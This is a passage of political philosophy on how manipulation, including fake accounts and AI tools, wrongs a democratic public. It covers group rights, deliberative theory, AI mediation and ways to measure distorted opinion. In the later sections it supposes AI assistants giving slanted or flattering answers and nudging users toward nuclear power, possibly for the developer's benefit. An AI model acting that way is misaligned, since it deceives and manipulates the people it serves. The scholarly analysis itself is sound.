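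A duty to disclose who is behind political accounts could work in the same way. Suppose disclosure would cost the investors £50,000. The information would almost never change what happens to any one voter, so her interest in knowing could hardly justify that cost, but the combined interests of ten million voters easily could. By hiding, the investors breached a duty to the voters jointly and so wronged the public, even though, on this view, only individual human beings have minds or interests.

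Some of what the investors did wrong can be explained without this account. If manipulating one voter wrongs her, her own interest is enough to justify a duty not to do it. Raz's conditions matter for duties too burdensome for any one person to demand.

Some goods are collective in a stronger sense. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who asked in *Can communal goods be human rights?* whether there could be rights to such goods, gives the example of a convivial party. A guest can enjoy the conviviality only if the others are enjoying it too, whereas each person benefits from clean air individually. The referendum involved both kinds of good. Each household benefits separately from cheap water, but a person can share in making a joint decision only if others take part.

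Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, doubts that there is a stable position between the corporate view and individual rights. She argues that sharing an interest does not make it weightier, just as an orchestra playing a single note produces the same note, only louder. The number of people who share an interest can still justify a duty, but then the right more plausibly belongs to the individuals who benefit, as with clean air. She thinks the example of the party also fails. If the group itself enjoys the party, this is the corporate view again, and if each guest enjoys the evening in the others' company, the benefit is individual.

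She may well be right about who benefits, but there is still a reason for citizens to hold some rights jointly, which is that it prevents any one of them from deciding for the rest. The encyclopedia notes that if one person alone had a right that her nation govern itself, she would have a right over her compatriots' lives that they lacked. Likewise, a voter who could insist on a new referendum or excuse the investors, whatever the others wanted, would be deciding for ten million people.

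### Complaints that belong to each citizen

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, holds that a social structure is objectionable only if some individual has an objection to it on her own behalf. He is mainly concerned with claims against inferiority, which a 2024 review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains as claims against being subordinate to others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. He adds that even if groups can have other kinds of claims, only natural individuals can be one another's inferiors.

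Kolodny holds that a democratic decision comes from a process that gives everyone an equal opportunity for influence. Politicians can still change people's minds by rational argument, which he contrasts with deception and manipulation. The investors acquired influence over the water company that other citizens lacked, so each of those citizens can object. Christiano argues that manipulation divides a society unequally, and on his argument too the complaint belongs to individuals.

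Philosophical republicans would object even before the investors did anything. Their core idea, as Kolodny describes it, is that people are unfree when exposed to someone's power to interfere with their choices. If the investors can secretly swing any close referendum, citizens are arguably exposed to such a power even in years when the investors don't use it. Kolodny thinks the republican idea mixes up two worries, one about invasion and one about social rank. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) takes up the suggestion that republicans should adopt non-subordination as their ideal instead.

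Equality does not explain the whole complaint, though. Suppose the investors' software had been free to everyone, and both sides had used it equally well. Nobody would have had more power than anybody else, but the result would still have depended on which voters it fooled. Lovett, in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, similarly argues that equality alone cannot explain why it matters to democracy when people let political elites determine their opinions.

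Lovett and Zuehl make the same point with a thought experiment. A reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws, and a country replaces its legislature with it. Everyone is equally powerless, so nobody is anyone's political superior. Lovett and Zuehl think citizens would still have lost something valuable, namely authorship of their common life.

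On one account, millions of voters can be joint authors of a law in the same way that two people who paint a house together can be joint authors of its colour, though neither controls it alone. Both painters want the two of them to paint the house blue. One plans to do the front and back and the other the sides, and each will go ahead only if the other does. Having many co-authors does not shrink anyone's authorship, on this account, because authorship depends on how much the *shared* intention influenced the result.

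The intention also has to be the voter's own. Lovett and Zuehl say that people manipulated into their convictions are poorly placed to be authors of their lives, and that democracy loses some of its value where such convictions are widespread. One manipulated voter in a hundred does not make them widespread, but in a close vote, those few voters can deprive everyone else of authorship as well. If the No voters shared an intention to keep the water company, 5,060,000 people could have been joint authors of that decision. Manipulation instead led 100,000 of them to help bring about a sale they would otherwise have opposed.

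This seems the best explanation of what went wrong, since it doesn't require a group mind and still applies when everyone has equal means of manipulation. But it implies that the winners of an honest vote enjoy more self-government than the losers. Lovett and Zuehl accept this, but reply that losers often win at other times and can be joint authors of broader decisions, such as having a public health service at all or settling disputes democratically.

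### Winners, bystanders and people not yet born

Most of the 5,040,000 people who voted for the sale would have done so anyway. They may still have a complaint, even though they got what they wanted. On the corporate view, their wishes don't matter, because the victim was the people as a body, and they belong to it. On the joint view, they shared everyone's interest in an honest vote. On Kolodny's view, they were still not the investors' equals, even though the investors' extra influence happened to favour them this time.

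The position of the voters who genuinely supported the sale is harder to judge if the complaint is about authorship. A vote can contribute to a result without deciding it, so on Lovett and Zuehl's account these voters seem to have jointly authored the sale. But Lovett and Zuehl also doubt that people express their intentions when a third party keeps arranging the world so that those intentions come true. The genuine supporters were a minority until the investors made them a majority, so the sale was at best partly their own work.

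Six million voters never saw the fake accounts, but they have a complaint on each of the three views. Depending on the view, they can complain as members of a wronged people, as joint holders of a right to an honest vote, or as citizens whose equal say the investors overrode. They would have no complaint if the only wrong were manipulating individuals. Both points also apply to someone who saw the accounts and ignored them.

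The views have different implications for someone born ten years after the referendum. She has the strongest grounds for complaint on the corporate view, because she joins a people that was already wronged, just as a new student joins a university that is still owed money. On the joint-right view, the right belonged to the people who were citizens at the time of the vote. She can share their continuing interest in honest votes, but the investors did not wrong her. On the individualist view, nobody denied her a say, since she would have had none in an honest referendum either.

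She may still object if the sale is hard to reverse. Lovett and Zuehl think there is something undemocratic about government by the "dead hand of the past", such as a constitution that binds people who never chose it. But an honestly approved sale would bind her just as much. On this view, the manipulation adds only the harm, if any, that the sale does her, such as higher water bills.

### What the investors would owe

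The natural remedy is to hold the referendum again. Subtracting 100,000 Yes votes would be quicker but would treat the voters the investors manipulated as if they had no right to vote. Lovett and Zuehl suggest that we may owe people self-government even when their political preferences are not authentically theirs. The manipulated voters would therefore vote again like everyone else, and could choose the sale again if they still favoured it. Genuine supporters of the sale might lose the second vote, but they were entitled only to an equal say in the decision.

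Suppose the truth comes out after thirty years, when a new owner has broken up the company and no vote could restore it. On the corporate view, the victim still exists, so the investors could apologise to the people through its parliament and hand over their profits to the treasury. If citizens held the right jointly, the apology should go to them together, and no single citizen could accept it for the rest. But many will have died, and millions of adults will never have had a vote in the referendum. The encyclopedia reports Newman's objection that a jointly held right passes to a new holder whenever the group's membership changes. It answers that this may matter little in practice if members' interests stay much the same.

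On the individualist view, the investors should apologise to each surviving citizen, and again to the people they switched, who can also complain about how the investors treated them personally. Parliament could not forgive the investors on anyone else's behalf. A profit of £50 million would come to only £5 for each person who voted, so paying it into a public fund would make more sense than sharing it out. An individualist can support that without believing the state was the victim.

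### A people with no fixed will and no fixed edge

A critic may say that the people had no will for the investors to violate. Opinions shift during every campaign, and the budget example shows that a majority can want incompatible things. Whoever chooses the order of the votes then largely chooses the policy, because that country will end up with a deficit if it votes on taxes and spending first, and with lower spending if it votes on taxes and the balanced budget first.

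This counts against the corporate view, which requires a people to have reasonably consistent aims. It is a much weaker objection to the other views. Kolodny describes the people's will as something "constituted by a process" in which everyone has an equal opportunity for influence, so that will need not exist beforehand. Similarly, a jury has no verdict before it deliberates, but someone who bribes a juror still wrongs the defendant. Critics of the investors can therefore say that the investors corrupted how the people was making up its mind, as long as they can explain what an uncorrupted process would look like. They should avoid saying that the people *really* wanted to keep the company.

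There is also no agreement about who belongs to the people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* uses the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should belong to the group that makes decisions. A vote cannot settle this question without a prior decision about who may vote. A decision about drinking water, for example, also affects seventeen-year-olds and foreign residents, and may affect people across the border who live on the same river.

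For most purposes, the electoral roll defines the group well enough. The ten million people on it had been given the decision, and the investors took it from them whether or not the roll should have included more people. The boundary is a bigger problem for the joint view, because if a shared interest is all that makes people a group, the group with an interest in the water company may be larger than the electorate. Raz avoids some of this problem by counting only the interests that people have as members of the group.

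A foreign resident had no vote for the investors to override. If she should have had one, her complaint about lacking it is against the state, and she would have that complaint even if the referendum had been honest.

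## What public deliberation needs and how manipulation damages it

A critic who says the water company investors corrupted how voters made up their minds needs an account of how voters should decide. Deliberative democrats, who have the most developed account, think a decision's legitimacy comes partly from the discussion before the vote, so a campaign can damage democracy even if every ballot is genuine and the count is correct.

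### Conditions for forming opinions well

Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, holds that a decision is legitimate only if equals could have reached it through free and reasoned agreement. He describes an ideal procedure with four conditions:

- Nothing binds the participants in advance except the conditions of the discussion itself.
- They give reasons for and against each proposal, and those reasons settle its fate.
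- Everyone can make and criticise proposals, and nobody's money or power affects their chance of doing so.
- They look for reasons that all of them can accept, and take a majority vote if they fail to find any.

Cohen expects people's interests to change as they argue, so a shift in opinion isn't necessarily damaging. It does damage when something other than reasons produces it, or when some people have more means of producing it than others. No real electorate meets his conditions. In a passage quoted in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he says that his ideal and that of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas exclude inequalities of power by definition. But we can still ask whether a campaign moved a country further from the ideal.

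Habermas starts from communicative freedom, a person's ability to accept or reject a claim and to ask for the reasons behind it. A speaker who respects this freedom has to risk rejection, which a manipulator tries to avoid. Habermas extends the idea to a whole society through the public sphere, the network of conversations, meetings and media in which people notice problems and form opinions that put pressure on legislators. Gaus, who defends a Habermasian account, thinks individual contributions need not be rational or impartial, provided that the process as a whole is open, inclusive and directed towards understanding.

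In 2012 the political scientist Jane Mansbridge and colleagues set out a "systemic" approach, which judges the whole network of forums as well as each part. As Stone explains, they expect the system to inform people's opinions (its epistemic function), promote respect between citizens (its ethical function) and include everyone (its democratic function). A newspaper that prints only one side of a story does badly when judged by itself, but it may help the system by exposing a scandal its rivals ignored. Owen and Smith doubt that this approach still expresses the deliberative ideal, partly because they worry that a system could perform all its functions while hardly any citizens deliberated.

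On the systemic approach, one misleading leaflet does little damage if opponents rebut it and voters hear the rebuttal. A manipulative campaign is much more serious if it overwhelms whatever would have corrected it.

### Burying good reasons

In 2011 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for reassembling five shredded documents. A team from the University of California San Diego let the public work on the puzzle online, and thousands of volunteers soon helped the team reach second place. Then saboteurs began stacking pieces and dragging them to the edges of the board. Hundreds of volunteers quit, and the team lost. Heath (2021), in *Post-deliberative Democracy*, reports that two people, including a member of the winning team, did almost all the damage.

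Heath thinks public debate is vulnerable in the same way, because it is also a competition and some competitors gain when the discussion gets nowhere. Habermas's rules for discussion forbid lying but let anyone introduce any assertion, so a participant can follow the rules and still keep raising new issues until time runs out. Heath also cites research by Gary King and colleagues, who estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts in one year. Most of the posts seem to have changed the subject instead of defending the government. After riots in Xinjiang, for example, paid posters wrote about veterans and President Xi's "Chinese Dream".

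The posts make it harder to find good arguments and harder for people with the same complaint to discover each other. Persuasion experiments would miss this damage, since the posts may not change anyone's opinion of the government. The comparison with the puzzle is imperfect, because a troll can bury an argument but usually can't take it apart. But burying arguments is cheap, and language models make it cheaper by writing large numbers of plausible posts without a paid workforce.

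### Employers and employees

Christiano's case that manipulation violates political equality depends on how people learn about politics. Christiano calls manipulation "objective" when it is impersonal and works on only a fraction of its targets, and those it manipulates are not to blame. The manipulator need not intend to set back their reasoning, but she must welcome that effect.

He points out that citizens with equal votes and equal rights to speak can still have unequal informational power. This power includes the ability to understand how politics affects their interests and aims, and to spread information to others. He compares having a vote without this understanding to having a car without knowing how to drive it or where to go.

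Following the economist Anthony Downs, Christiano assumes that people gather information until looking for more is no longer worth it. How well they do this depends on what they have already picked up at school, at work or from friends. He imagines two groups who mostly talk among themselves. Employers are businesspeople, lawyers and other professionals whose jobs require them to follow law and politics, and they share what they learn with each other. Employees do simple work, have no union and no say in how the firm runs, and learn little about politics at work. Their friends have similar jobs and can't tell them much more. Nobody in the model is innately cleverer than anyone else.

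The gap then tends to widen because Employers know enough to see what they are missing and where to look for it, while Employees rely more on whatever catches their attention and have less practice at judging sources. Employers also have more money to spend on campaigns and targeted messages, and their interests conflict with those of Employees on matters such as redistribution. Employers are therefore better able to send manipulative messages and less likely to be fooled by them.

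Christiano's principle of political equality allows unequal power only where it gives the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have. In the model, the inequality leaves Employees with less power, because Employers can use Employees' votes to advance Employers' own aims. Employers can't reply that Employees should have informed themselves, since people often can't tell what information they lack. Christiano concludes that the inequality violates citizens' right to take part as equals, and that objective manipulation is a way of exercising that greater power.

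His main remedy is to give workers more power, through unions or a say in running their firms, so that they pick up political knowledge at work as Employers do. Some evidence supports this, as studies he cites find that union members know more about economic and workplace issues than other people in the same jobs.

Christiano calls his argument extremely speculative. Its weakest point is probably the assumption that political knowledge protects people from manipulation. A lawyer who follows politics closely has more opinions to defend and more skill at defending them, which could make her easy to manipulate with messages that flatter those opinions. Christiano also acknowledges that employees can partly protect themselves by following a party that broadly represents their interests, even if they don't know much about policy.

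AI assistants could narrow the gap by telling an Employee, at almost no cost, what a tax bill would do to her wages. But an Employer would own the assistant, and the Employee might not know enough to notice if its answers were slanted. Whether assistants make the two groups more equal therefore depends heavily on how honest the answers are.

### Mistrust and false signals

Benn and Lazar's worry about suspicion also applies to people who were never fooled themselves. In an essay on communicative justice for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar argues that members of a healthy public must have good information and know that the others have it too and use it sensibly. A well-informed voter who believes that fake accounts have duped half the country has little reason to respect the result if she loses.

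*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes how mistrust can reinforce itself. Partisans tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and people who expect the other side to break democratic norms have a reason to break them first. A campaign of fake accounts posing as fanatical opponents could exploit this without changing anyone's policy views. The damage may be reversible, since research the paper cites found that correcting such misperceptions increased support for democratic norms.

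Manipulation can also mislead officials about what the public thinks. Suppose a ministry consults on a new road and receives 20,000 genuine comments, 12,000 against the road and 8,000 for it. A developer then submits 10,000 fabricated comments in favour. The ministry counts 18,000 for and 12,000 against, so a road that 60% of genuine commenters opposed appears to have 60% support. No citizen has changed her mind or seen the campaign. The developer has deceived the ministry, but the people who wrote genuine comments also have grounds for complaint, because the fabricated ones cancelled their influence.

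If the ministry discovers the fraud but can't tell which comments are real, it may stop taking consultations seriously, which would hurt genuine commenters a second time. One safeguard is to verify people's identities while letting them post under pseudonyms. Enríquez and colleagues report that some deliberation platforms already do this.

### Who gets attention

Lazar's main concern is how to distribute attention. Communication requires one person to express something and another to attend to it. Posting online takes almost no effort, so attention is the scarce resource, and he regards dividing a scarce resource among equals as a question of justice. Platforms cannot avoid the question, because they must show posts in some order and every order favours some speakers over others.

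Lazar applies John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to speakers. The chance to reach an audience, like the chance to get a job, can depend on talent and effort but should not depend on race or other morally irrelevant characteristics. For audiences, he argues that attention should go where it best serves people's interests, such as forming accurate beliefs and finding others to act with, and that platforms have special reason to ensure that structurally disadvantaged groups don't fare worse. These aims can conflict, and he gives neither automatic priority. His view is more demanding than the one held by Cohen and the political scientist Archon Fung, who defend a fair opportunity to speak but say it doesn't include a right to have others listen.

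Lazar's account suggests that honest speakers are also victims of manipulation. If a thousand fake accounts fill people's feeds before a referendum on hospitals, a nurse with a good argument may lose an audience she had a fair chance of reaching. She can object to that even if the accounts persuade nobody.

Unlike Cohen and Fung, Lazar does not ask people to argue in terms of the common good, partly because privileged people find it easier to argue that way. He asks only that people tolerate and trust each other enough to talk and to accept a fair decision. This standard is easier for a real public to meet than Cohen's. But somebody has to decide which posts serve people's interests, and a company that did so could steer opinion in the name of justice. Lazar recognises this problem and argues that good aims alone don't give anyone the right to govern public communication.

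### Democracy without deliberation

Minimalists ask much less of democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter and his successors see it as a competition for votes that lets people replace their rulers peacefully and doesn't require anyone to deliberate. Bächtiger and Beste give the standard argument for low expectations, which is that politicians don't want to deliberate and citizens aren't able to.

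Heath thinks deliberative democracy may once have been a plausible account of public debate but no longer is. In any competition with rules, players gradually find tricks that the rules don't prevent, and their rivals copy them. A politician can make a false accusation knowing that her opponent will have to repeat it to deny it, and that the repetition will fix it in people's minds. Editors used to do much to limit such tricks. Now citizens have to do this themselves, and they have little incentive to because one vote hardly ever decides anything. Heath calls the systemic approach a "promissory note" because nobody has shown why partisan distortions should cancel out instead of making each other worse.

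His point about incentives is strong, but he goes too far in saying that open public deliberation has become impossible. In the experiments on British issues, chatbots changed people's minds most when they concentrated on factual claims, which would be surprising if people had stopped responding to reasons. But many of those claims were false, and people could hardly tell.

Much of what deliberative democrats object to isn't wrong on the minimalist view. Minimalists see a campaign that lowers the tone of debate or distracts from serious issues as ordinary competition. But the one check they rely on is voters' ability to remove bad rulers, and voters can't do that if they don't know who is responsible for what, or where to vote. So the phone calls that falsely told minority voters their polling places had closed would be wrong on the minimalist view too, as would a government's campaign to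 blame its own failures on the opposition, if it worked by deceiving people.

Christiano's argument also doesn't depend on a deliberative account of democracy. Even if an election only adds up votes, a manipulated vote may advance someone else's interests at the voter's expense. Prescott-Couch, in *Democracy and the Contemporary Media*, separates this concern about equality from others, including bad policy, loss of perceived legitimacy and damage to self-government. Rejecting the deliberative account of self-government leaves the other concerns in place. But someone who values democracy only for its results would have no democratic objection to manipulation that produced better policies, though it could still wrong the people manipulated.

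Heath's account gives campaigners a partial excuse. Like Parfit's fishermen, they can say that holding back alone would change little and put them at a disadvantage. This is a fair defence of copying a mild trick that every rival already uses, but a poor defence of inventing a new one, which makes the competition worse for everyone once rivals adopt it.

Heath proposes improving public services, making institutions more accountable, and insulating decision-making from some popular pressure. He has also proposed protecting particular exercises in deliberation. One way to do this is to use minipublics, in which a small group of citizens discusses an issue under controlled conditions. But minipublics take part of the decision away from everyone else. Stone argues that their critics implicitly appeal to popular sovereignty, and that including a diverse group of citizens does not answer this objection.

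### AI as a mediator

James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion are hard to achieve together. A referendum offers equality and participation but little discussion, while a citizens' assembly offers equality and discussion but includes few people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI could ease the trilemma, using Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" as its example.

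Each person in a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of statements that might express common ground, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. People then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. In experiments with groups of up to five, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

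Tessler and colleagues suggest including 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process for ten clusters of tables and finally for the clusters together. This method, which still needs testing in real settings, would involve 111 rounds of mediation by the same system. The biases of 111 human mediators might partly cancel out, but a bias in the system could push every round in the same direction.

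The experiments found no statistical link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs. But after participants submitted their criticisms, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight. This weighting is a political choice, even if some people would welcome it as protection for minorities, and whoever sets the voting rule can influence it.

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support deliberation on a large scale, but they distinguish finding agreement in what people have said from generating a consensus for them, which they think risks replacing human deliberation. The Habermas Machine writes consensus statements, although participants can criticise and rank them. Enríquez and colleagues also cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions.

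Other uses of AI leave more of the thinking to people. In one experiment, suggesting politer wording improved partisan conversations without shifting participants' views on policy. In another, people's positions became less extreme after a chatbot asked them to explain their arguments but gave them no new information. A chatbot that flatters people makes them more extreme and more certain, and they tend to regard it as unbiased.

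Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to strengthen the informal public sphere. This would stop a biased model from deciding policy, but the model could still influence the opinions people bring to the vote. Participants judged the Habermas Machine's statements more impartial than those of human mediators, which would make a slanted version harder to notice. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions of how they would rank the statements and letting them correct those predictions. That would catch mistakes about their preferences, but it would not reveal a good compromise that the machine had never drafted.

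## The difficulty of saying what opinion would have been otherwise

Anyone who says that a campaign distorted public opinion needs a baseline, meaning the opinion that would have existed without the campaign. The water company example supplied one by stipulating that the sale would have lost by 120,000 votes without the fake accounts. Nobody has such a figure in real life, and some sceptics think it is a mistake to look for one. Political preferences are endogenous, meaning that the political process helps to produce the preferences it is supposed to respond to. Parties, schools, newspapers and pollsters all shape what the public thinks, so removing one influence does not reveal an authentic opinion free of the others.

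### Manufactured will

Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942; 2006 edition) contains the classic statement of this objection. He wrote that people put less effort into mastering a political problem than into a game of bridge, because they suffer at once for a mistake at bridge but hardly ever for one in politics. He argued that interested groups can therefore shape the will of the people and, within wide limits, create it, so that the will we see in politics is largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will". Schumpeter thought advertisers had less power than politicians, because people eventually stop buying a bad cigarette, however pretty the girl in the advertisement, while voters can rarely try out a policy with little at stake and see what happens.

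In his view, accurate facts don't solve the problem, because political information that has any effect is nearly always selective. He called selective but correct information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth".

In a footnote, however, Schumpeter concedes that even genuine wishes come from a person's surroundings, including past propaganda, and that the line between genuine and manufactured will is hard to draw. His discussion of shoes suggests that experience can make a want genuine whatever its origin. Manufacturers may have helped create the desire for shoes, but buyers have since tried many pairs and know what they want. If so, most people's opinions about nuclear power have had little chance to become genuine, because few people have experience to test them against.

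Question wording adds to the difficulty. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme was chosen by 72% when it was described as certain to save 200 people, but by only 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths, so it is hard to say which programme people really preferred. Polls on nuclear power also vary. *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025), from the American Nuclear Society, reports that surveys agree on high support but sometimes differ widely in the details. One survey asks about nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity", which someone could favour while opposing any new plant.

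The political scientist James Druckman found in 2004 that framing effects often shrank or vanished when people heard a rival framing or talked with others who had heard one. People's opinions after open argument are probably less arbitrary than their answers to a single survey question.

Preferences can also be suspect when nobody has tampered with them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to illustrate what he calls adaptive preferences. The fox's wants have shrunk to fit his options without his noticing. Similarly, a woman who can't afford to leave a town with a nuclear plant may come to believe that the plant is safe because she would otherwise live in fear. This strengthens the sceptics' case, since an unmanipulated opinion may not be authentic either. But it also suggests that we can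 criticise an opinion for how it formed without knowing what would have taken its place.

### Disch on leading and misleading

The political theorist Lisa Disch accepts that representatives help create the preferences they represent, but doesn't think this discredits democracy. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she recalls that campaigners in the 1970s persuaded Americans who hadn't been worrying about lead in their petrol to pay more for unleaded.

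Disch welcomes such efforts for a democratic reason. The people most likely to organise without prompting are the wealthy, when they think their property is under threat. If representatives could respond only to demands that arose spontaneously, they would mostly serve those people. She is therefore willing to tolerate some influence that an idealist might call manipulation.

She still draws a line, and her example is the Iraq war. On the account she cites, American and British leaders had already decided to invade but acted as if the search for weapons would determine whether they did. She thinks this was worse than an ordinary lie because they staged a whole process to win public support. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, proposes a broader test she calls reflexivity, which is roughly whether the political system as a whole lets people contest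 what others say and do in their name.

The fake accounts in the water company example fail the first test because they faked neighbours' opinions. A system that sincerely presents a one-sided selection of facts would pass it, but might fail the second if its users never heard the other side. Neither test depends on what people wanted beforehand. This is consistent with Disch's theory, but it means she cannot say that a representative betrayed wishes people already had, unless those wishes came from an earlier round of representation.

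### Opinion before the influence, and without the technology

Suppose an AI assistant gradually makes its users more favourable to nuclear power. Everything it tells them is accurate, but it often mentions nuclear power's low carbon emissions and few deaths per unit of electricity, and rarely mentions that new plants tend to run over budget. Over two years, the share of its users who want new plants rises from 50% to 60%. Among similar people who don't use it, the share rises from 50% to 56%.

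Compared with what users thought before, the shift is ten points. This baseline is easy to measure and reflects an opinion people actually held. But using it means attributing to the assistant any shift caused by other events in those two years. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that support for more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to about 60% in 2025. Gallup, quoted by ANS, attributed a similar rise partly to growing openness to nuclear power as a low-emission source. Using this baseline also means counting learning as harm, even though someone who opposed nuclear power because she thought reactors emitted a lot of carbon loses nothing by finding out that they don't.

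The shift is only four points compared with what opinion would have been without the technology. A randomised experiment such as Kalla's estimates this kind of difference, which is the right measure of how much the assistant changed opinion. The figure does not show whether the influence was acceptable, because a good physics teacher might also move her pupils by four points.

The opinions people would hold without the assistant aren't a neutral baseline either. Suppose the nuclear industry ran a misleading advertising campaign that raised support among non-users to 65%, while support among the assistant's users, who checked the advertisements with it, reached only 60%. By this baseline, the assistant reduced support for nuclear power, though it may only have protected its users from the advertisements. The comparison also gets harder as the technology spreads. If nearly everyone uses an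 assistant, the few who don't are unusual, and they still hear the assistant's facts from their friends.

### Fully informed opinion

A more ambitious baseline is what people would think if they knew all the relevant facts. It explains why the woman who learned about carbon emissions has no complaint, and why someone shown only selected facts might have one. Political scientists have tried to estimate informed opinion from surveys, roughly by assigning less informed people the answers given by well-informed people of the same age, income, race and so on.

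The method assumes that knowledge is the only important difference left between the two groups. But someone who has read a great deal about reactors may have done so because she already liked them. Two people who know every accident statistic may also have different values, and so disagree about how much weight to give a tiny chance of a catastrophe. And since nobody knows everything, someone has to decide which facts are relevant, which is what critics of the assistant dispute. If informed support for new plants were 58%, the assistant would have moved users slightly too far, and if it were 70%, not far enough. But no survey could settle the question between people who disagree about what an informed person needs to know.

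### Opinion after fair deliberation

One approach, drawn from deliberative theories of legitimacy, is to ask what people would think after a fair discussion. James Fishkin's deliberative polling is meant to measure this. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

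In 2021, 962 Americans deliberated in this way about climate and energy. Fishkin and Larry Diamond report in Persuasion's *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?* that participants' scores on factual questions rose from 62% to 78%, and that Republicans joined Democrats and independents in majority support for a new generation of nuclear energy. A control group that didn't deliberate hardly changed its views on climate. By this baseline, the assistant seems to have moved people in the right direction.

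The nuclear proposal, however, concerned plants "that minimize waste and safety risks". This wording assumes away two of the main objections, and somebody who doubts that such plants can be built has no good way to answer. The organisers acknowledged in Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy* that people return to their old opinions to some degree afterwards. Other effects last longer. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants in an earlier event still voted differently from a control group about a year later.

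Even a perfect poll would show only what opinion people would reach by deliberating. If I forge your signature on a petition you would have signed, the petition expresses your view, but I have still wronged you. An assistant that led people to the opinion they would have reached by deliberating, but did so by hiding the costs of nuclear power, would be open to a similar objection.

### DeliberationBench

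*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberation as a benchmark for AI, testing whether talking to an AI shifts people's opinions in the same directions as deliberation did. It covers 65 proposals on 12 topics, taken from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics concerned chatbots, and the rest included taxes, benefits, voting, and climate and energy.

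The experiment had 4,088 American participants, recruited online. The researchers assigned each participant one topic and one of six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted with it about travel. In the topic discussions, the researchers' only instruction to the models was not to reveal their name or maker, so the experiment came close to testing the models' ordinary behaviour.

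About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person moved 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These figures include movement in either direction, so they cannot be compared with the 9.4 points out of 100 by which the British chatbots moved people towards a chosen position. They also include some movement that would have happened anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

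Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, and the association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had chatted about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so an association would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others.

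In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, while after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a citizen from the other party is less likely to do.

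The researchers see several limits to the benchmark. Experts chose what went into the briefing materials, all the participants were American, and polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model could also score lower because it informed people better than a deliberative poll does. The researchers don't want developers to train models to score well, because a model might reach similar results in a different way.

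The most serious limit for the nuclear case is that the main result is a pattern across many proposals. A model could match deliberation on most of them and still push people the wrong way on one. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large divergences individually, especially those that benefit the model's developer. AI companies use a great deal of electricity and may well gain from new nuclear plants. But deliberation also increased support for nuclear power, so if an assistant pushed its users that way for its developer's benefit, there might be no large divergence to investigate.

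### Standards for the process alone

The remaining option is to judge only how the influence works, without a baseline of opinion. For the nuclear assistant, we would ask whether its claims are true, whether it mentions the main objections without being asked, and whether it would cite facts that lowered support as readily as facts that raised it. Some of the companies' neutrality rules take this approach. The assistant rarely mentions costs, so it does badly on the second question whatever its users end up thinking.

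Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, argues that a people rules if it controls policy and nobody else controls its opinions. He imagines an autocrat whose adviser can persuade him of anything. The autocrat controls policy, since whatever he decides will happen, but the adviser controls the autocrat and is therefore the real ruler. Influence alone isn't enough for control. A voter who adopts her party's position may reasonably be treating it as a sign of what the policy would do. To control public opinion, elites would need to be able to give the public any opinion they chose, and Ingham sees no reason to expect this where political competition is genuine.

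To apply this test, we need to know whether the assistant's maker could have turned users against nuclear power just as easily, not what they would have thought without the assistant. Rival assistants might prevent such influence by giving people other facts. But the six models in DeliberationBench influenced people in much the same way, so having several companies does not guarantee much competition between views.

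Process standards have their own problems. Giving both sides equal space misleads people when the evidence is lopsided, and deciding which objections deserve mention requires some idea of what an informed person would want to know. Process standards also don't measure how much difference an influence made. A court deciding whether to annul an election would need to know this, so it would have to estimate what would have happened without the influence.

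It therefore seems best to use different baselines for different questions. We can measure the size of an influence by comparison with life without the technology, and use standards for the process to judge whether the influence was acceptable. In the assistant's case, the effect is four points and the fault is that it leaves out costs. Schumpeter's objection defeats the claim that manipulation suppressed the public's authentic opinion, but critics of hidden sponsors or one-sided answers don't need to make that claim.

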